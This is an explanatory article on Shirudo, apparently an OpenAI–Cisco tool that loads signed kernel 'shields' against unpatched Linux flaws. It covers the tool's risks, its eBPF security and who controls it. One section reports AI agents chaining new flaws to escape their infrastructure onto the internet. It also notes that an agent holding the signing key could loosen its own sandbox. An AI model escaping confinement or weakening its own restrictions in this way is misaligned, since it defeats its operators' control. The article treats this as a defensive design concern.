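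### Which method suits which case?

In the table, the delays come from individual cases, so they give only a rough idea of how long each method takes.

| | Full patch | Live patch | Virtual patch | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | In the faulty code | In the running kernel, in place of the faulty function | On traffic, before it reaches the program | At a kernel hook or in an application's bytecode |
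| Does the flaw remain? | No | Not while the live patch is loaded | Yes | Usually |
| Restart needed? | Yes, of the machine or the application | No | No | No |
| Who writes it? | The software's maintainers, then the distribution | The distribution or a specialist company | The filter's vendor or a security team | A security team or an AI agent, with an operator's approval |
| Typical delay | 1 to 26 days for Dirty Frag, plus the wait for a restart | About 3 days for Copy Fail on most major distributions | About a day for Log4Shell | 26 to 30 hours for Cloudflare's program; Shirudo's developers aim for much less |
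| Main way it fails | The owner puts off the restart | Nobody has built one for that kernel | The attacker rewords the attack or avoids the filter | No suitable hook exists, or the attacker finds another route |

Owners who can restart with little disruption, for example one server at a time, should normally install the full patch as soon as they have tested it. Silvanovich describes how some large vendors can deliver a few urgent fixes much faster than their usual updates, which reduces how long a stopgap is needed.

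For a serious kernel flaw on a machine that is hard to restart, a live patch, if available, is better than a shield because it fixes the flaw itself and has no approved list to maintain. A shield makes more sense in the days before the live patch arrives, or on a custom kernel for which nobody sells one. It is also better when a few programs need a feature that all others should lose, as at Cloudflare. If no program needs the feature, blocking the module is simpler.

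A network filter is often the only practical choice for a closed appliance, because the owner can't load anything onto it. A filter is also a good first step when one web flaw affects many different applications. It can't do much against attacks that start on the machine itself, including those that exploit most of the kernel flaws discussed here.

The methods work well together because they fail for different reasons. After a flaw like Java4Shell, a company could turn on a filter rule on the first day, add a shield to its most exposed servers once it had tested one, and patch them all over the following week. It should test the patch on a machine without the shield, because the shield might block the exploit and hide the fact that the patch hadn't worked.

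A shield keeps running after a live patch until the operator deletes it, because the patch leaves the kernel's build ID unchanged. Restarting into a corrected kernel changes the build ID, which can retire the old shield automatically. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel ignores kprobes in a function once a live patch has redirected it. A detector watching the same function for a second, unpatched flaw could therefore stop raising alarms while still appearing to be loaded. The operator should rerun that detector's reproducer after every live patch that touches the function.

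## Could a shield break or weaken the system it protects?

A shield can interrupt the service it protects, and the software that delivers shields can give attackers a new way in. Both have happened with earlier security tools, although Shirudo is too new to have a track record.

### Blocking ordinary work

The most likely problem is that a shield refuses harmless requests, because an attack and a normal request may use the same operation, as Zorz points out. To limit this risk, Shirudo tests each shield with ordinary traffic, runs it in monitoring mode and removes it quickly if something goes wrong. The tests should find the common conflicts, but they miss conflicts with any work that doesn't happen during testing.

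Suppose a billing server runs a job once every 90 days, and the job needs an operation that the shield refuses. A week of monitoring has a 7 in 90 chance of including that job, or about 8%. Monitoring more servers helps if they run the job on different days. With 50 of them, the chance that at least one runs it during the week is

1 − (1 − 7/90)^50 ≈ 0.98

The extra servers don't help if they all run the job on the last day of the quarter. A small company also has fewer machines to learn from than Cloudflare, which could survey hundreds of thousands of servers within hours.

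Some requests occur only when a machine starts. For example, cryptsetup, a disk encryption tool that can use AF_ALG sockets, normally runs at startup. A team that monitored a running server might see no use of these sockets and approve a Copy Fail shield with an empty list of exceptions. If Shirudo loaded the shield before cryptsetup ran at the next restart, an encrypted disk might not open.

Emergency procedures are easy to miss too. A company may restore a backup or switch to its reserve data centre only once in several years, and a shield that interfered would do so when the company most needed the procedure to work. The operator can reduce this risk by rehearsing those procedures with the shield on, but a rehearsal takes longer than the few hours in which Shirudo's developers want a mitigation ready.

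Quickly removing the shield limits the damage but doesn't undo it. The server stops refusing requests, but somebody still has to rerun the failed billing job and find out which customers the failure affected. Removal also exposes the flaw again, so the operator needs a narrower shield or another stopgap ready.

### How much do the checks slow a machine?

OpenAI and Cisco don't appear to have published any measurements of Shirudo's effect on speed. The nearest comparison is Cloudflare's program for restricting user namespaces, which added 6,844 processor cycles to a permitted request, or about 2.3 microseconds on a 3 GHz processor.

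The added processor load depends mainly on how often the kernel reaches the hook. The extra work would take up about 0.2% of one processor core at 1,000 requests a second and 23% at 100,000. Cloudflare's program adds almost no load in practice because programs rarely create user namespaces, but the same amount of work on every network packet could be a serious burden.

The results for PET, the research system from 2023, fit this pattern, since its slowest program was the one that checked incoming packets. With every program loaded, the total slowdown was about 10%, so an operator who never removes old shields could end up with a noticeably slower machine.

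*SoK*, a 2025 study by Huang, Sampson and colleagues, reports that administrators often turn off BPF LSM for performance reasons. Shirudo relies on BPF LSM to block attacks and to protect itself, so these administrators would have to turn it back on to use Shirudo.

### Flaws in eBPF itself

Huang and colleagues systematically reviewed memory safety in eBPF to learn how eBPF programs could damage the kernel's memory despite the verifier. They examined all 102 memory-safety flaws found in 2024 that came with a working demonstration. Of these, 17 had CVE numbers, and the other 85 came from Syzbot, an automated system that tests the kernel with generated programs.

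Some of the verifier's checks were wrong. To save time, the verifier skips a path through a program if it seems equivalent to one it has already checked. In CVE-2023-2163, an earlier flaw cited as an example, the verifier failed to track how one register's value depended on another. It could then treat a dangerous path as equivalent to a safe one and skip it.

The verifier also lacked other checks. In CVE-2021-4204, a program could reserve 64 bytes of memory and then give the kernel an address 128 bytes past the start. The verifier accepted the address because the kernel function that received it had no stated size to compare it with.

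The verifier also checks only the eBPF program, not the kernel helper functions that the program calls. Huang and colleagues examined every helper used by the programs they tested and found that none contained memory checks. The helpers' developers had assumed that the verifier would catch any misuse, so the helpers don't stop a bad program that gets past it.

By the time of the study, Syzbot had reported 325 memory errors in the eBPF system since January 2016. More than half dated from 2023 or later, and 45 were still unfixed. Better testing may explain part of that rise, but the verifier has also become harder to get right. By Linux 6.11, it had grown to more than 22,000 lines of code, about eleven times its original size.

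The authors judged the existing defences weak for different reasons:

| Defence | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Special permission to load eBPF programs | Optional, and doesn't stop an attacker who exploits an accepted program |
| BPF LSM | Optional, and often turned off |
| General protections for kernel memory | Cover only some kinds of attack |
| Automated testing | Can't try every possible program |
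| Confining a program to its own memory | Leaves data shared with the kernel exposed |
| Checking memory accesses as the program runs | Too slow to use everywhere |

They also compared twelve individual systems, including the verifier, and found that none fully covered any class of memory error.

These results are less worrying for Shirudo because they concern programs that attackers or testing tools built to cause trouble, and an attacker can't load such a program on a Shirudo machine without a valid signature. The signature requirement blocks the usual way of exploiting a flaw in the verifier, so a machine that previously accepted unsigned eBPF programs could become safer in this respect.

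Ordinary eBPF programs also did fairly well. An analysis of 157 public ones couldn't prove the safety of between 1.62% and 3.74% of their memory operations, compared with 8.81% for a set of ordinary C programs. Most of the unproven eBPF operations may be harmless, since the analysis lacked some information about the kernel.

A shield could still trigger a verifier flaw by accident. An AI agent that rewrites a program until the verifier accepts it is doing on a small scale what Syzbot does, and it may stop at a version that passed only because of a bug. Huang and colleagues also cite research showing that several eBPF programs can together overflow the kernel's stack even though each has passed the verifier separately, so an operator should test a new shield alongside the ones already running.

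The eBPF Foundation, the industry body that directs eBPF's development, paid the consultancy ControlPlane to study the threats to eBPF and released an audit of the verifier's code by the security firm NCC Group. Its *Threat Model and Independent Verifier Audit Examine the Security of eBPF* (2024) gives a more favourable assessment, concluding that eBPF is generally "a highly secure technology". The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because ControlPlane looked at how organisations should deploy eBPF safely, while Huang and colleagues looked for programs that could defeat its checks.

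*Strengthening eBPF Security* describes continuing work on the weaknesses, through further independent reviews and new tools for catching memory errors in compiled eBPF programs as they run. Mulligan, who wrote it, works for Isovalent and sits on the foundation's board, and so has an interest in eBPF's reputation.

Attackers can also target the security programs that run on eBPF. In May 2026, a researcher reported that attackers with high privileges could silence three leading eBPF monitors while they still appeared healthy, according to OffSeq's *All three major eBPF security monitors (Falco, Tracee, Tetragon)*.

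In principle, Shirudo's sealing should address this. Its LSM program controls every request to the kernel's eBPF facility, including requests from root, and the three monitors had no such protection. But nobody seems to have published a test of Shirudo against this attack, and an attacker with full control of the kernel could get around the LSM program. Regular "keepalive" messages might not reveal the problem, since the silenced monitors also continued to report a normal status. A better check would be to trigger a harmless test event on each machine and see whether the alert arrives.

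### A signed mistake

A signature doesn't prove that a shield is correct, and the delivery system will distribute a bad shield as quickly as a good one.

Suppose an operator has 10,000 machines that check the manifest every ten minutes. At 12:00 the operator publishes a shield that refuses some valid payments, and every machine has loaded it by 12:10. Complaints arrive, and at 12:25 the operator adds a manifest entry to delete the shield. The last machine removes it by 12:35. Each machine runs the faulty shield for 20 or 30 minutes, depending on when it checks the manifest.

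If the operator had used the manifest's selectors to send the shield to 100 machines first, the same mistake would have affected 1% of the fleet. Waiting an hour at 1% and another at 10% would delay full protection by two hours, which still leaves time to meet the developers' goal of well under 24 hours. But a staged release wouldn't catch a failure in the billing job that runs once a quarter.

A worse mistake would be a shield that refused nearly every network socket. The machines couldn't contact the registry, so they would never receive the entry telling them to delete the shield. Restarting might not help, because Shirudo reloads its upatches at startup. An administrator would have to repair each machine locally. As a precaution, every target could test its connection to the registry after loading a shield and unload the shield if the test fails.

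On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Windows security software crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't stay running long enough to receive the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. The cause was an invalid memory read inside the Windows kernel. The eBPF verifier is designed to reject programs that could make such a read, so a shield is less likely to crash a machine. However, the verifier would still accept a shield that cut off the network.

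A faulty shield's signature also remains valid after the shield is withdrawn. Secure Boot, which checks startup software, has had a similar problem. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) reports 11 Microsoft-signed startup programs with flaws up to a decade old. Attackers could use these programs to get past Secure Boot because the signatures were genuine. The programs have since lost their approval, according to Fadilpašić's *Experts find attackers can exploit decades-old UEFI flaws to gain access* (2026).

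An attacker would still have to get past Shirudo's other protections to load a withdrawn shield. The ESET finding also affects Shirudo more directly, because an attacker who can defeat Secure Boot may be able to change the startup process and enrol their own key.

### A stolen operator key

An attacker who stole the operator's private key could sign upatches that every target would accept as genuine, but would still need a way to deliver them. For example, an attacker with root on the shop's web server could use the key to load eBPF programs that Shirudo would otherwise refuse, but only on that server.

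If the attacker could also change the registry and the manifest, they could reach the whole fleet. A new entry that applied to all machines would take effect within one round of checks, and further entries could delete the real shields. The verifier would still examine any eBPF program, but a program that passes can read sensitive data or refuse almost any request. A malicious Java upatch could do more harm, because the verifier doesn't examine it and it could access the same customer data as the application it ran in.

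The TPM record should reveal the attack, since it would list upatches that the operator never published. But the operator has to compare the record with a list that the attacker couldn't change. If the operator used the registry as that list, the false entries would look legitimate.

Recovery could be slow because replacing a key in the sealed keyring normally requires restarting every machine. On a four-week restart cycle like Cloudflare's, the last machines would keep trusting the stolen key for almost a month unless the company restarted them sooner.

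A spare key might avoid some of those restarts. Fastabend and colleagues say that the LSM rule for loading eBPF programs can check a key's serial number as well as its keyring. In principle, the operator could use the spare key to sign a new rule that rejects the stolen key. Their slides don't describe how to do this, so an operator should test it before relying on it.

The usual precaution is to keep the private key in a hardware device that signs files but never reveals the key. The attacker then can't copy the key but could still misuse a build system that is allowed to request signatures. An operator could also use separate keys for separate groups of machines. With ten equal groups, one stolen key would expose 1,000 of the 10,000 machines, but the operator would have to sign each shield ten times.

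### Amazon's hot patch for Log4Shell

The closest precedent for a shield that weakened its system is a hot patch from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which injected protection against Log4Shell into running Java programs. AWS released it on 12 December 2021, three days after Log4Shell became public. Its purpose was much the same as Shirudo's. AWS's *Reported Apache Log4j Hotpatch Issues* (2022) describes the hot patch as an immediate mitigation that gave administrators time to patch fully.

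The tool looked for Java programs on a machine and patched them automatically. AWS made versions for single servers and for several systems that run containers, according to *AWS's Log4Shell Hot Patch Vulnerable to Container Escape and Privilege Escalation* by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. Owners could also install the tool outside Amazon's cloud.

Containers let applications share one machine while restricting what each can do to the others and to the machine itself. To patch a Java program, the tool started another Java process without ensuring that it had the same restrictions as the original, according to The Hacker News (2022). A hostile program in a container could exploit this flaw to escape and take over the machine. Even outside a container, an unprivileged program could use it to become root.

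Tenable's *Hot Patches for Log4Shell Introduced Multiple Vulnerabilities in Amazon Web Services* quotes Unit 42's finding that "every container" in a patched environment could exploit the flaws, so the danger extended beyond containers with vulnerable Java applications. Each of the four CVEs had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

AWS needed two attempts to repair the tool, because its first fixes, released in December 2021, were incomplete. Tenable's *CVE-2021-3100* (2022) describes the original fault as a failure to copy the permissions of the Java program. From version 1.1-16, the tool gave its own process the same limits on administrator powers and the same control groups as the program it was patching, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2022-0070* (2022). AWS and Unit 42 made the problem public in April 2022.

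The mistake in Amazon's tool was in the software that delivered the change to the Java program. That software ran with high privileges and interacted directly with untrusted programs. A signature would not have helped, because the faulty tool did come from Amazon. Testing the tool against Log4Shell wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because the change itself worked.

An eBPF shield avoids this danger because the kernel runs it at a hook, without starting a helper process for each application. Java shields are closer to Amazon's case. Bisi says they load in "configured JVMs" at startup, which suggests that an administrator chooses the applications in advance. That would be safer than searching for anything that looks like Java.

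In the Elasticsearch test, the team attached the shield to a program that was already running. The published accounts don't specify what privileges the attaching program had or whether Elasticsearch was in a container. An operator would want to see a test with a hostile program in a neighbouring container before using this method on shared machines.

### Can a shield reveal the flaw?

Attackers can learn about a flaw from the published shield that blocks it, and how much they learn depends partly on how precise the shield is. A shield that refuses AF_ALG sockets reveals only that something reachable through those sockets is dangerous, while one that checks whether a certain length exceeds 64 at a certain point in a driver reveals almost exactly where the mistake is. The more precise shield is better for the system's owner because it blocks less ordinary work, but it is also more useful to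 an attacker.

A package that includes a reproducer reveals even more, which is another reason to leave the reproducer out of anything published.

Patches provide good evidence that attackers can learn from a defence. SiCk used the public patch for Dirty Frag to write a working exploit within two days. Nobody appears to have documented an attack that was developed from a published shield, which is unsurprising because Shirudo was only released in late November 2026.

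If the patch is already public, a shield usually gives attackers little new information, because they can read the patch itself. It might still draw attention to a fix that looks like routine maintenance. The risk is greatest when no patch exists, because the shield could then be the first public sign of the flaw, and nobody could install a permanent fix.

An operator can keep a shield in a private registry, and Shirudo's labels should stop other programs on the target from reading it. This works less well for a vendor with thousands of customers, any of whom could pass the shield on. Keeping shields private also conflicts with one of the project's aims. In the statement Zorz quotes, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hopes teams will share their protections so that others "don't have to start from scratch". For a flaw under embargo, the sensible compromise is probably to prepare the shield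 privately and publish it when the embargo ends, so that defenders have it on the first day and attackers get no early warning.

### Does a shield delay the patch?

A team with a working shield has less reason to patch quickly. Amazon anticipated this risk in a security bulletin, which said that customers with the hot patch should still update Log4j "as quickly as they safely can" (AWS, 2021). The advice does not show how many customers delayed the update.

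In one documented case, Cloudflare chose to wait for its usual restart cycle after Copy Fail. This was reasonable because it had tested its eBPF program and scheduled the patch. We can infer little from this about a company with no fixed schedule, where a shield might remain the only defence for a year.

No study seems to have measured whether shielded machines get their patches later than others. A company could find out by comparing the time from patch to restart for similar machines with and without a shield. Teams tend to use shields on machines that are already hard to restart, so the comparison would have to account for that.

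A delay isn't always harmful. Suppose a shield stops 90% of attacks, and the patch would otherwise arrive after 20 days. If attacks come at a steady rate, the owner is better off with the shield until the wait reaches

20 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 200 days

If a shield stops only half the attacks, the limit is 40 days. These figures are optimistic for long waits, because attackers who find a way around a shield can share it, and the shield then stops far fewer attacks. The owner also rarely knows what percentage of attacks the shield stops.

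Fastabend and colleagues describe a manifest with entries to add and delete a shield, but they don't mention an expiry date. Automatic expiry could force a decision, but it would expose the machine if nobody had installed the patch by then. It would be safer to give each shield a review date and a named person responsible for the patch, and to keep counting the machine as unpatched in every security report until the corrected software is running.

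## Who can use Shirudo now, and who controls it?

Anybody can download Shirudo, but few companies could run it on live servers yet. Zorz says production use requires a Linux kernel with Shirudo's own patches and a TPM 2.0 chip, which most recent servers have. Shirudo is also still pre-release software, and Kovacs considers it unready for production.

Trying Shirudo is much easier. oaoage's *OpenAI と Cisco が Shirudo を公開。再起動なしで脆弱性の経路を塞ぐオープンソース* (2026), from a small Japanese news site, mentions a self-study lab and a quickstart that runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. The virtual machine presumably comes with a suitable kernel, so users don't need to change their own. They can also test Shirudo in staging mode. Engineers from Cisco and OpenAI plan to explain the design in an online session in mid-December.

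### The first restart

Shirudo works without a restart only if the operator has already restarted the machine into the patched kernel and enrolled a key at startup.

The owner could usually install any missing patch during the same restart, so Shirudo helps little against the flaw that led the company to adopt it. It mainly helps against flaws found later.

Suppose a company restarts its machines in equal batches over 28 days. After a week, a quarter of them can load shields. If a serious flaw becomes public that day, the company has to restart the rest early or find another stopgap for them. Every later kernel must also contain Shirudo's patches, or the machine will lose some of its protections at the next update.

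### How much of it is already in Linux?

Ordinary Linux includes some of the kernel features that Shirudo needs. It has had BPF LSM since version 5.7 and basic signature checking for eBPF programs since version 6.18, released at the end of 2025.

In October, Fastabend and colleagues listed several "recent kernel additions": a reworked signed loader, the BPF keyring, network messages sent from inside the kernel, and labels on the file system that holds the shields' links. Their slides don't give a Linux version for any of them. Seven weeks later, Zorz still listed separate kernel patches as a requirement, so at least some of this code was probably missing from the kernels people could ordinarily install.

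Borkmann, one of Shirudo's developers, has long been a maintainer of the kernel's eBPF code, which should help get the patches considered. But changes that affect file systems or security modules normally need other maintainers' agreement too. Once the patches are merged, a distribution that keeps an older kernel for years would have to backport the features, or its customers would have to wait for its next major version.

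### Which users are ready?

Companies that run large fleets and build their own kernels are best placed to use Shirudo now. Cloudflare, for example, already compiles, tests and distributes its kernels, so adding a set of patches would be a fairly small change. It also has engineers who can review a shield.

Companies that rent virtual machines have less control over the hardware. The large cloud providers offer virtual TPMs, which follow the same standard as the physical chip. Shirudo would presumably accept one, but the evidence would then also depend on the provider's software. Customers who rent only space for containers usually can't choose the kernel, so the provider would have to adopt Shirudo.

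Most companies use a kernel from Ubuntu, Red Hat or another distribution. To run Shirudo now, they would have to replace it with one they built themselves. They would usually lose the distribution's support for the kernel, including live patches, and would have to rebuild the kernel for each new security fix. A shop with one web server would be taking on permanent maintenance work to postpone a reboot of a few minutes, so it would do better to wait until its distribution supplies a suitable kernel.

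The developers need the distributions' cooperation to reach such customers, but they have bluntly criticized how distributions work. Fastabend and colleagues call the practice of "enabling every possible Kconfig" broken. Kconfig is the system of options that determines which features go into a kernel. Distributions turn on many of these options because they don't know which ones their customers need, and each one adds code that an attacker might reach.

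Makers of appliances and embedded devices can choose the kernel and the hardware, so they could include Shirudo in a new model. Borkmann and Fastabend list embedded and air-gapped devices (those cut off from other networks) among the machines Shirudo is meant for. Support for ARM64 and RISC-V processors makes this more practical. Using Shirudo on older devices is harder, since many small ones have no TPM and their owners can't add one.

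An air-gapped device can't contact a registry on the internet. Its operator could run a registry inside the isolated network and carry new packages in on a disk, but each new shield would be delayed until the disk arrived.

On a closed appliance, the manufacturer would probably be the operator. It would enrol its own key and seal the keyring, so the owner couldn't load a shield from anyone else. A hospital with an unpatched scanner would still depend on the manufacturer but might get a shield sooner than a full update.

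### Hardening and confining AI agents

An upatch can also restrict a machine without targeting a known flaw. Fastabend and colleagues list "massive hardening" first among the things Linux systems need, ahead of faster mitigations. For instance, a server that never uses AF_ALG sockets could refuse them permanently. An operator who had done this before April 2026 would have blocked Copy Fail without knowing it existed.

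Linuxiac also lists sandboxing for containers, for Kubernetes Pods (groups of containers that run together) and for AI agents. Suppose a company lets a coding agent work on one of its servers, and the agent needs only one project's files and a connection to one package store. An upatch could use the LSM hooks for opening files and making connections to block the programs the agent starts from any other files or connections. A shield against a CVE is temporary, but the company would keep this upatch for as long as it used the agent. A mistake in the upatch would mostly affect the agent's work.

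The developers have a reason to take this use seriously. Their slides include a passage labelled "Hugging Face", taken from a technical report, about AI agents that chained together several new security flaws. The agents gained greater access to the infrastructure they were running on and reached the wider internet.

An eBPF sandbox could have blocked some of those steps, such as an unapproved connection. It would be much weaker against an agent that had taken control of the kernel, because the sandbox also runs in the kernel. Hardening and shields would leave the agent fewer kernel flaws to exploit. The company would also have to keep its signing key away from any agent it wanted to confine, because the agent could use it to sign an upatch that loosened its own restrictions.

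Some of this work is unfinished, including the labels for containers' control groups. But the connection counters in the October slides suggest that the developers already had an upatch that controlled network connections.

### Who controls the code?

Shirudo's main licence, BSD 2-Clause, requires little more than that people who redistribute the software keep the copyright notice and disclaimer, so a company could build a closed commercial product on it. The eBPF programs are available under either BSD 2-Clause or the GPL, the Linux kernel's licence. The GPL requires anyone who distributes a modified version to provide the source code on the same terms.

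The second licence is there because the kernel lets an eBPF program attach to LSM hooks only if the program declares a GPL-compatible licence. Operators who write shields for these hooks must also declare one. They don't have to publish a shield that they use only within their company. But if a vendor sends a shield to its customers, the licence lets those customers pass it on, which makes a shield for an unpatched flaw harder to keep secret.

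The code is on GitHub under the shirudo-dev account, which is separate from Cisco's and OpenAI's accounts. LeMagIT indicates that Isovalent leads the work in practice. OpenAI invites developers, security researchers and infrastructure operators to contribute, but it isn't clear who will decide which of their changes to accept.

In 2021 Isovalent handed control of Cilium, its networking software, to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body that looks after open-source projects. A similar move for Shirudo would reassure companies that compete with Cisco or OpenAI. Even without one, the licence lets anyone copy the code and develop it separately. The kernel patches would take the most work to maintain, because someone would have to adapt them to each new kernel until Linux accepted them.

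### Who controls the shields?

A target accepts shields signed with its operator's key. A properly sealed machine loads a shield from Cisco or OpenAI only if the operator signs it or has enrolled that company's key, so control of the code doesn't give either company control of anyone's machines.

In his launch statement, Brockman favoured sharing protections but didn't name a collection that operators can download them from. Setting one up would be technically simple, because upatches use ordinary package registries.

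Operators could use a shared collection of shields in two ways. They could download a shield's source, test it against their own traffic and sign it themselves. Or they could enrol the collection's key and accept its shields directly. This would be faster, but anyone who stole that key could sign shields for every subscriber. Operators would also need to enrol the key at startup, before they knew which shields the collection would offer. For most companies, signing each shield themselves is worth the extra work.

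### What do Cisco and OpenAI gain?

Cisco already sells this kind of protection in two products, Isovalent's Runtime Security and Live Protect, which is built on Shirudo's predecessor, Tetragon. Cisco could eventually use Shirudo in both, in which case outside developers would be helping to test and improve software that Cisco sells. Cisco's own hard-to-patch devices also give it a reason to maintain Shirudo even if few other companies adopt it.

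OpenAI sells the models that can write the shields. Reproducers for the 489 flaws in the Shirudo experiment would cost about $340,000 at the roughly $700 per flaw that OpenAI's October run cost. A hundred companies working separately would spend $34 million in total, while a shared collection would require the work only once. Open sharing would reduce each user's spending on models, although it might also bring in more users.

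Both companies have a commercial reason to stress how slow patching is and to publish their successful tests first, though that doesn't make their results wrong.

The published design doesn't tie Shirudo to OpenAI's models, and any agent that can run command-line tools should be able to use it. The launch test used Codex, but the October slides describe the 489 detectors only as "LLM generated". A company with strict secrecy rules could run an open-weight model on its own computers to avoid sending details of an unpatched flaw to an outside provider. Zheng and colleagues tested such models, and their results suggest this choice might mean more failed attempts.

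Access to the strongest models could be a greater obstacle. Building a reproducer can be close to building an exploit, and AI companies restrict that kind of work. According to oaoage, OpenAI offers its cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber, through Daybreak Red, a programme that screens applicants. A small company may find it harder to get approved for such a model than to install Shirudo.

### The Secure Infrastructure Project

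Shirudo is the first part of a larger OpenAI and Cisco initiative that Wheatley calls the Secure Infrastructure Project. That name may not be settled, since Cisco calls Shirudo itself the new project in the headline of its press release, and the summary describes the larger plan only as an "open source effort".

Its stated aim is to make the computing infrastructure for AI secure by design. According to Wheatley, the two companies want systems to be hardened by default and immutable, meaning that nobody changes a running system's files and updates replace the whole system. Owners should be able to rebuild a system from an earlier good state after an attack. The plan also calls for TPMs and for using reinforcement learning, in which an AI improves through trial and reward, to let systems safely test their own defences.

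Shirudo covers only part of this. It uses the TPM and can harden a machine, but it doesn't rebuild one. A company that could replace its servers quickly and without interruption would also need shields less, because it could install each patch by replacing the servers. If the larger project succeeds, Shirudo may matter less on those systems and remain useful mainly for machines that are hard to replace.

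Rebuilding a machine from an earlier good state may bring back a flaw that its owner has since patched. Shields could help, because a rebuilt machine that fetched the manifest at startup could load the old shield again if the operator hadn't deleted the shield's entry.

The initiative is so far mostly a set of principles. Thomas Graf, who explained its reasoning, argues that attackers now exploit more flaws before anyone discloses them, and he expects open-weight models to make this normal. That is a good argument for hardening and easily rebuilt systems, but a weaker one for shields against particular CVEs.

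### Early reactions

Bisi, who works with cloud systems, wrote a favourable but cautious assessment of Shirudo four days after the launch. Bisi had earlier examined four critical flaws in mature software, some of which several teams had found almost simultaneously, and concluded that fixing flaws was becoming a bigger bottleneck than finding them. Shirudo appeals to Bisi because it addresses that problem with signed, verifiable mitigations. Bisi still considers patching everything at once the right goal, but "rarely an operational plan".

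Bisi also calls the system requirements "the practical catch" and wants technology executives to ask hard questions before they get excited. Bisi has not yet used Shirudo in a real environment, so these views are an informed first impression.

LeMagIT is more sceptical. Its headline describes the shield as "encore loin de parer tous les assauts" ("still far from warding off every attack"), and its summary says the system has yet to be tested in real-world use. The developers' own October figures support the headline, at least for the kernel.

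LWN, which follows the kernel closely, assessed the underlying technique in May, before Shirudo had a public name. Its concern about the shortage of hooks is still consistent with the developers' list of unfinished work.

Bisi's team plans to study Shirudo more closely before the end of 2026, but this is not a plan to deploy it. A cautious company could sensibly do little more with software at this stage.
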